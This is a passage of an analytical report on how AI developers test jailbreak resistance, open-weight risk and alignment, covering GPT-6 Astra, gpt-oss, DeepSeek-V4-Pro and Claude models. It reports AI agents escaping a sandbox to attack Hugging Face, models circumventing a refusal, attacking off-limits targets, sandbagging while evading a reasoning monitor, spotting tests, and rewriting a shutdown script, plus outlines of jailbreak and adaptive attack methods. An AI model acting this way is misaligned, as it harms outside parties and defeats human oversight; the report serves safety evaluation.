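| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement, as OpenAI acknowledges, because attack programs wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. As a check, half the prompts came from an attack program that was not used in Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking prompts overall, so even if it refused every one in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar ones. That is a good result for a model with no other protection.

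Other tests covered more of the system:

- OpenAI's automated attackers replayed old hacking jailbreaks and tried variations on them, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. But a search for new methods did find jailbreaks that got help with building exploits. OpenAI added fixes, and was still testing them when it published the card.
- Four private red-teaming companies could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which take into account how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much skill the model loses.
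- SecureBio, a non-profit, sent harmful and harmless biology requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

About one in six of SecureBio's harmful requests therefore still got a substantive answer, though some such answers can be far more dangerous than others.

The private companies' result looks like progress, since companies with similar access had found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI needed to fix. But OpenAI does not publish how many hours the companies spent testing Astra, or how many lesser jailbreaks they found. OpenAI says one part of its own automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours. This count is incomplete and the attack programs had become more efficient, so it can't be compared with the larger figure OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6.

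The biggest gap in the system card is the lack of any result from the UK AI Security Institute on how well Astra's safeguards resist misuse. The institute's published tests cover only how Astra behaves when nobody is directing it and how easy it is to monitor. The institute may have attacked the safeguards too, but if so, OpenAI did not publish the outcome. Without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether a leading expert would need hours or weeks to break them.

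### Who could use what

OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its most dangerous skills. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, users could do defensive work such as secure code review but could not create exploits. OpenAI gave advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that looked risky got a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of requests.

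In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak Blue tier. A stolen Daybreak account could therefore be more useful to a criminal than most jailbreaks, and red-teaming the public version would not reveal that weakness. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

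The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. It launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card specifically for this model. A separate card is sensible, because Astra's refusal rates are of little use in judging a model built for tasks that Astra refuses.

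### Why a more capable model needs stronger safeguards

OpenAI also published Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks. Astra completed nine of them at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. Across all its tests, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

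The more a jailbroken model can do, the more depends on its safeguards. A rough way to combine capability and robustness is:

risk per attempt = chance that the jailbreak works × harm it makes possible

On OpenAI's hacking prompts, the share that got past the model's own refusals fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra. If a jailbroken Astra can do more than five times as much harm as a jailbroken Sol, each jailbreak attempt is now more dangerous despite the better refusals. The comparison is even worse for Astra on tasks that Sol cannot complete. Of Irregular's ten tasks, Astra completed at least three that Sol never did. Jailbreaking Sol would be of little use for such tasks, so a jailbreak of Astra that works on them adds a new risk.

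Lower running costs also make it worthwhile to spend more on finding a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker pays $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and $200 for each network it is used against. The total cost per network falls from $20,200 for one network to $400 for 100. A jailbreak that takes an expert several weeks to find may therefore still be worth paying for, unless OpenAI detects it after the first few uses. For a model like Astra, how quickly OpenAI detects and fixes jailbreaks matters about as much as how hard the first one is to find.

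### Decisions before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model mainly responsible, so even perfect release tests would not have prevented the attack.

Use by staff carries its own risks. Models in internal use can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). As recently as May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for US and European legal requirements, covered internal use only "in some cases".

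The Japanese report gives a detailed account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
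| Release | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means how reliably the model does what its developer intends, including when nobody is checking. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A model must pass it and then go through a period of restricted use before staff in general can use it as a coding agent. According to 日本時事新聞, the tests before internal use check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and replay past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved.

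The system card includes results from tests of both kinds. In one test, after a second AI model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, off-limits target. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of trials and Astra in none. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI does not say which of its tests can block a model or what score counts as a pass.

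Other results in the card make these numbers less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted. But a misaligned model that can recognise a test and hide its intentions could pass an alignment evaluation.

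The UK AI Security Institute found worse behaviour in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected, correctly, that the setting was simulated, and nobody knows how much that affected its behaviour. OpenAI judged that this result did not justify withholding the model.

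### Can a bad result stop a model?

OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short at any stage. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether the evidence is good enough therefore also run the company that wants to launch the model. For Astra, the group and the leadership relied on an internal report with more detail than the public card.

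Outside assessors have a limited role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. Better access would help the assessors find problems, but it would not by itself give them the power to stop a launch.

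OpenAI has nonetheless delayed work several times:

- Some time before 20 July, it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. The company wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.
- In August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. After the Hugging Face attack it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was rewriting its safety rules at the same time.
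- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because one in training had gained limited internet access. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI also reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It launched the model 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical. This is the clearest case of a test changing a release, and the test measured capability. The other delays came after failures had already happened.

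OpenAI has not published a case in which a jailbreak test or the new alignment evaluation stopped a model. That may be because Astra passed, or because engineers fix most problems before the formal review. Without published pass marks, outsiders can't tell a strict review from one that every model passes. OpenAI's standard for monitoring is also unclear. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not say what the limit is.

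A written safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low, could make the reviews easier to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. A useful safety case for a model like Astra would state in advance what OpenAI will do if experts find a universal jailbreak within hours.

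## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

OpenAI's system for stopping a model within seconds works only on computers OpenAI controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep the model even after someone finds a serious flaw. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI prepared for this by making a version as dangerous as it could and measuring the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 with documentation that did not cover safety testing.

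### Why refusal rates are not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that such tests examine only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so an attacker may not have to alter the model themselves.

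Mistakes also last longer when the weights are public. Suppose a developer learns a month after launch that its model is far more useful to poisoners than it appeared in testing. If the developer hosts the model, it can start blocking those requests that day, after attackers have had a month of help. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using the model for as long as it is useful to them, and can improve it with data and training methods that did not exist at the time of testing. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore has to estimate what people could do with the model over several years.

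### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes and ran its worst-case tests on the larger one, which fits on a single high-end AI chip. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further, as such an attacker might.

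OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. The biology version trained with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The hacking version trained on 264 challenges from security competitions.

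OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached its "High" capability level, and whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. For comparison, it used its own o3, which it had rated below High, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology version did as follows on OpenAI's four main tests:

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
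|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack | Worse | About the same | Better |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Better than most individual experts, worse than their consensus |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse than the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Worse than the top fifth of experts |

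The model's answers showed extensive knowledge but were weaker at explaining why an experiment had failed. In tests by SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

Extra training hardly improved the hacking version. It scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws can make that many tries, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably can't.

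OpenAI had also removed some of the biology from gpt-oss's original training data, a protection that people cannot simply switch off. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little, though removing much more might work better.

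Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full capability, because their training sets were small and their software tools simple. This could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which errs on the side of caution.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version had reached the High capability level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that at least one existing open model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The release was defensible on the published evidence.

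### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished protocols and trained the model on more data about finding errors.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights (METR, 2025). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

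METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them even with METR. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. One recommendation was to drop that test because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of experts on some tests, but without the thresholds they can't tell how close it came to the level that would have stopped the release.

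The assumptions about the attacker also excluded some realistic cases. METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the improved weights. A malicious user would then start from a more capable model without paying for the improvement.

### The first-day jailbreaks

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that by the next day Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of the model giving instructions for methamphetamine, a petrol bomb, the nerve agent VX and malware. The screenshots do not show whether the instructions would work. In OpenAI's own test with known jailbreaks, the larger model had given safe answers between 97.9% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the subject, so testing against a fixed list of jailbreaks had again overstated robustness.

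But the jailbreaks had little bearing on the decision to publish, because OpenAI had already assumed that attackers would remove the refusals. A jailbreak at best gives an attacker the original model without refusals, and OpenAI had tested that version and then tried to make it more dangerous. It would have been much more worrying if an outsider had fine-tuned gpt-oss to do far better in biology than OpenAI had managed.

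OpenAI offered $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks in the models. The challenge opened at the same time as the release, so its findings could inform the next open model but could not lead OpenAI to withdraw these.

Refusals still have some value in an open-weight model. A company that puts gpt-oss in a homework app needs the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a teenager using the app can't retrain it. A public jailbreak is a real problem for such a company, though the company can add its own classifiers.

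### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, both as a hosted service and as weights that anyone may use and alter. In Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI tested it with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. Three jailbreaks then succeeded almost every time:

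| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New jailbreak that needed more control over the model's input and output | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The most elaborate attack took ten times as long as the public one and worked no better, so an attacker had no reason to attempt it.

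Struppek and colleagues present the result as a warning about open weights, since nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. But they ran the attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that had already circulated on social media. The finding is strong evidence that DeepSeek neglected its hosted safeguards. It should change expectations about the open weights less, because a skilled attacker could remove the model's refusals anyway. It matters more for unskilled attackers, who can copy a prompt but lack the expertise and hardware to retrain a model of this size.

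DeepSeek published very little about its own safety testing. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the design, licence and training data but contains no red-teaming or risk results, and neither do the training and evaluation chapters of the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek may have run tests privately. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, of unknown scope and timing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades.

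DeepSeek later became more open, commissioning the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess a newer version of V4-Pro. Concordia published the results on 25 November, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. People who download the weights do not get those guardrails, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for them.

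### Capability and the available alternatives

The model's capabilities without safeguards are a better guide to the V4-Pro decision. CAISI found that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, V4-Pro solved 32% of the challenges, the same as the small GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

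The comparison with GPT-5 is worrying because OpenAI gave GPT-5's thinking version extra biology safeguards. If V4-Pro is as capable in biology, people can now run a similar model without those safeguards. It is uncertain how much risk this adds, because OpenAI added the safeguards as a precaution and CAISI tested V4-Pro on general science rather than help with weapons. A worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's would have given a much clearer answer, but DeepSeek published no such test.

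It is also hard to say how much V4-Pro added to what attackers already had. DeepSeek reported that it was about as good at coding tasks as the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, but answered 57.9% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 38.1% for the better of those two. A developer worried about specialist knowledge would have good reason to investigate that gap further, even if the coding results alone suggested that the release changed little.

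Anthropic also pointed to alternative models during the Fable 5 dispute, but that defence is stronger when the alternatives are open, because companies can repair or withdraw the models they host. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K2.6, so if it gives an attacker the same help as V4-Pro, keeping V4-Pro private would prevent very little. For the same reason, the existence of an equally capable hosted model with strong safeguards is a poor argument for publishing weights.

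Models with the same test scores can also differ in who is able to use them. Because gpt-oss fits on one chip, people who could not run a larger model may be able to run it.

### The case for open release, and the rising baseline

Open models have large benefits. Researchers can examine and alter them in ways that hosted services don't allow, and outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. CAISI, for example, ran V4-Pro on rented hardware. Open models also put pressure on prices. V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Hospitals and companies can keep private data on their own machines, and defenders can keep using a model even if its developer or a government shuts down the hosted version.

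DeepSeek made a similar case in a risk policy that it published on 3 December 2026, arguing that openness helps research, the economy, transparency and society's defences. Under the policy, hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the hosted service's guardrails, and will sort it into one of three tiers for each type of risk:

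- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the relevant safety tests.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open model but not the best hosted ones. It needs further analysis, stricter protections and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the best hosted models. DeepSeek may publish it only if the remaining risk is well short of the company's red lines.

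This is a large improvement on the V4 documentation, and the separate approvals would let DeepSeek host a model for a few months before making an irreversible choice. But the boundary between L1 and L2 depends on the strongest open model at the time. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest open one, a slightly weaker successor counts as L1 and gets less scrutiny, although it would have been L2 a month earlier.

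The standard can therefore loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it, just as it can when developers compare hosted models. This happened on a small scale during the gpt-oss review. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found somewhat weaker. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Since its release, gpt-oss has been part of the baseline for later models.

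Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend judging absolute risk as well as the change from existing models. A fixed limit would stop the drift, because a developer would have to hold back any model that reached it, however small the step from the last one. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, and DeepSeek's red lines could serve the same purpose. But OpenAI kept its threshold private, and DeepSeek's policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders may be unable to tell how close a model came to the limit until its weights are public.

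## What test results predict about attacks after launch

A developer that hosts its own model can rely on safeguards, so before launch it has to predict how well they will withstand unfamiliar attackers. Test results predict this fairly well for the kinds of attack that testers tried, but poorly for new kinds. This weakness explains much of the gap between developers' reports and the jailbreaks that outsiders find later.

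### Published defences against adaptive attackers

The gap is easiest to see in academic research, where the people who invent a defence usually also test it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection. Its inventors reported that attacks on a standard benchmark got past it 2% of the time, but a program that kept adjusting its attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Circuit Breakers uses similar training against jailbreaks, and an adaptive program got past it on every request in the test.

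Separate detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71%. MELON, which runs each task twice and compares the model's actions to spot planted instructions, failed 76% of the time against an attack program that had no information about it and 95% of the time when the program had details of its design.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people, counted as one team, succeeded every time.

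A near-zero success rate for known attacks therefore predicts almost nothing about how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. The search program had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers usually don't, so real attacks on the detectors might succeed less often. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### What a jailbreak costs

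Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether a competitor's are better. FAR.AI built its leaderboard to compare safeguards across developers, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Timm and colleagues built attacks by combining known techniques drawn from a set of 67. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

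The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. They tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more, and those that passed that round on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

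| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the developers is far too large to be an artifact of the method. Changing the assumptions behind the cost estimates changed the prices but never how the developers ranked. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, so Grok's and Gemini's results are good evidence that their developers had neglected cheap tests.

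The tester's skill also made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. A developer that tested only random combinations would have badly underestimated what one skilled person could do with the same techniques.

The prices are less reliable. Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24 for hacking on Grok 4.5, the cheapest subject for that model. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable. By that estimate, hacking costs $206 and is the most expensive subject in which they found a jailbreak for Grok. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

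The results were poor except in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. Measurement error may explain part of this. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the automated judges had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If judges miss a third of the successes, a jailbreak that works every time will score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The error can't have been that large for every attack, since ten combinations passed against Grok 4.3, but the count of zero is probably too low.

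The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI need even more care. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had broken an earlier version of its safeguards in six hours. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol either, after the institute had broken every version it tested. These results are compatible because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks such as the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how an unnamed model refused the institute's testers, who then used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture.

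FAR.AI also tested only conversations, not long hacking tasks that a model carries out with software tools.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) used attacks that adapt. An uncensored AI model attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to child safety. A scoring program picked out the apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed.

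| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises for the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Hacking requests only, search and rewording combined | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompts that got any reply, search and rewording combined | 91% | 56% | 76% |

Against Opus 4.8, adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed disguises. A developer that had tested only the disguises, with nearly 47,000 attempts, would have measured their success rate very precisely but missed the greater risk from adaptive search.

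Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the easiest to break overall. With adaptive search and persuasive rewording combined, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own tests had found the two Fable models about equally robust, but those tests covered hacking, where both also did well in Franco's study. Most of the difference came from subjects outside Anthropic's special protections. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 46% of attempts about psychological manipulation and 32% of those about white-collar crime. Anthropic's claim about hacking can therefore be roughly right and still be a poor guide to what people will get the model to say on launch day.

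Fable 5 often returned an empty reply. When Franco counts only prompts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeds about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Fable 5's advantage nearly disappears. The original rates, which include the empty replies, are more useful to a developer because an attacker who gets no reply gains nothing, and some of the empty replies may have been blocks by the classifiers.

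The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious flaw, which Franco acknowledges. A newer model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1, and nobody has repeated the Fable 5 tests with that newer model. A stronger attacker could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it, because Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 4.8 on child safety and hacking.

The judges also disagreed widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20% of the apparent successes and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 67%. If two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1. The safest conclusion is that Fable 5 was the most robust of the three, since this held however many votes Franco required.

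### The record of expert attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's record is the best available guide to what a skilled team will achieve. By October 2025 it had jailbroken every system it had tested, though the time it needed in biology had risen from minutes to hours. The institute reports that these jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A developer should therefore expect a team this skilled to succeed, and should use its tests to estimate how long that will take.

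That rise may understate how much the defences improved, because the attackers were improving too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A system that takes seven hours to break at launch may therefore take much less time to break a year later if its safeguards stay the same.

In the institute's competition data, differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. More capable models did slightly better on average, but a developer can't assume that its next model will resist jailbreaks just because it is more capable. The new model may even be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring model does not. Davies reports that some companies' recent models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

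The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories where they refused others. The institute's attack times also come from experts, and it expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, though a novice who can copy a finished one needs hardly any time.

### No success in *n* attempts

When testers find nothing, there is a simple way to work out how much risk their result leaves open. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is

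(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest plausible value of *p*, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the rule of three, if an attack's real success rate were higher than 3/*n*, testers would see it fail *n* times in a row less than 5% of the time.

The private bounty on Fable 5 had 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, so the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That sounds tiny. But at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further tries is

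1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

The 78% figure is the level of risk that 2,000 failures can't rule out, not a forecast, and the true rate may be much lower. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 tries have at most a 1% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row. A few thousand attempts therefore can't provide much assurance about a product that millions of people will use.

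The calculation assumes independent attempts, but people's attempts are not independent. Someone who thinks of an attack will try many versions of it, and colleagues will borrow the idea. Suppose the 2,000 submissions contained only 20 different ideas, and each idea either works in every version or fails in every version. The submissions would then count as only 20 tests, and up to 14% of such ideas could still work.

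Attackers also differ in skill, so two thousand failures by hobbyists are weak evidence that an expert's first attempt will fail. After launch, attempts depend on one another even more, because the first person to succeed can post the jailbreak for everyone else to use.

FAR.AI's random combinations are much closer to independent, because a program drew them from a fixed set of possibilities. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to get the price of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They assumed the highest success rate that the rule allows after a search that finds nothing, and calculated what an attacker would spend at that rate. If they had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the price would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. The estimate is sound for combinations of those 67 techniques, but it doesn't apply to attacks that use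 anything else.

### No success in *T* hours

Developers often report hours of testing instead of attempts, and a similar calculation works for those. If attackers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The true rate is unknown, but a uniform prior treats every possible rate as equally likely before the test. With that prior, after *T* hours without a jailbreak, the probability density for *λ* is *T* × e^(−*λT*), which makes high rates less plausible than low ones.

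The chance of no find in the next *H* hours is e^(−*λH*) for any particular rate. Averaging over all the rates gives

∫ *T* e^(−*λT*) e^(−*λH*) d*λ* = *T* / (*T* + *H*),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

After 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the chance that attackers find none in the next 9,000 hours is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The public can put in those 9,000 hours on launch day if 9,000 people each try for an hour. For a 90% chance of no jailbreak in those hours, the developer would need 81,000 hours of testing without one, or about 40 years of full-time work by one person.

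These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on the developer's choice of prior. A uniform prior treats very high rates as just as likely as low ones, which is pessimistic for a well-defended model. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives low rates more weight. The answer is then the square root of *T*/(*T* + *H*), so the same evidence gives 32% instead of 10%. Neither prior assigns a meaningful probability to there being no jailbreak, though the institute's record suggests that this omission matters little.

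A constant rate is also unrealistic. A given group of attackers finds the easy jailbreaks first and then slows down. Repairs slow the group further, though a new technique can suddenly speed it up. The formula also gives an hour of testing by a newcomer the same weight as an hour by one of the institute's experts.

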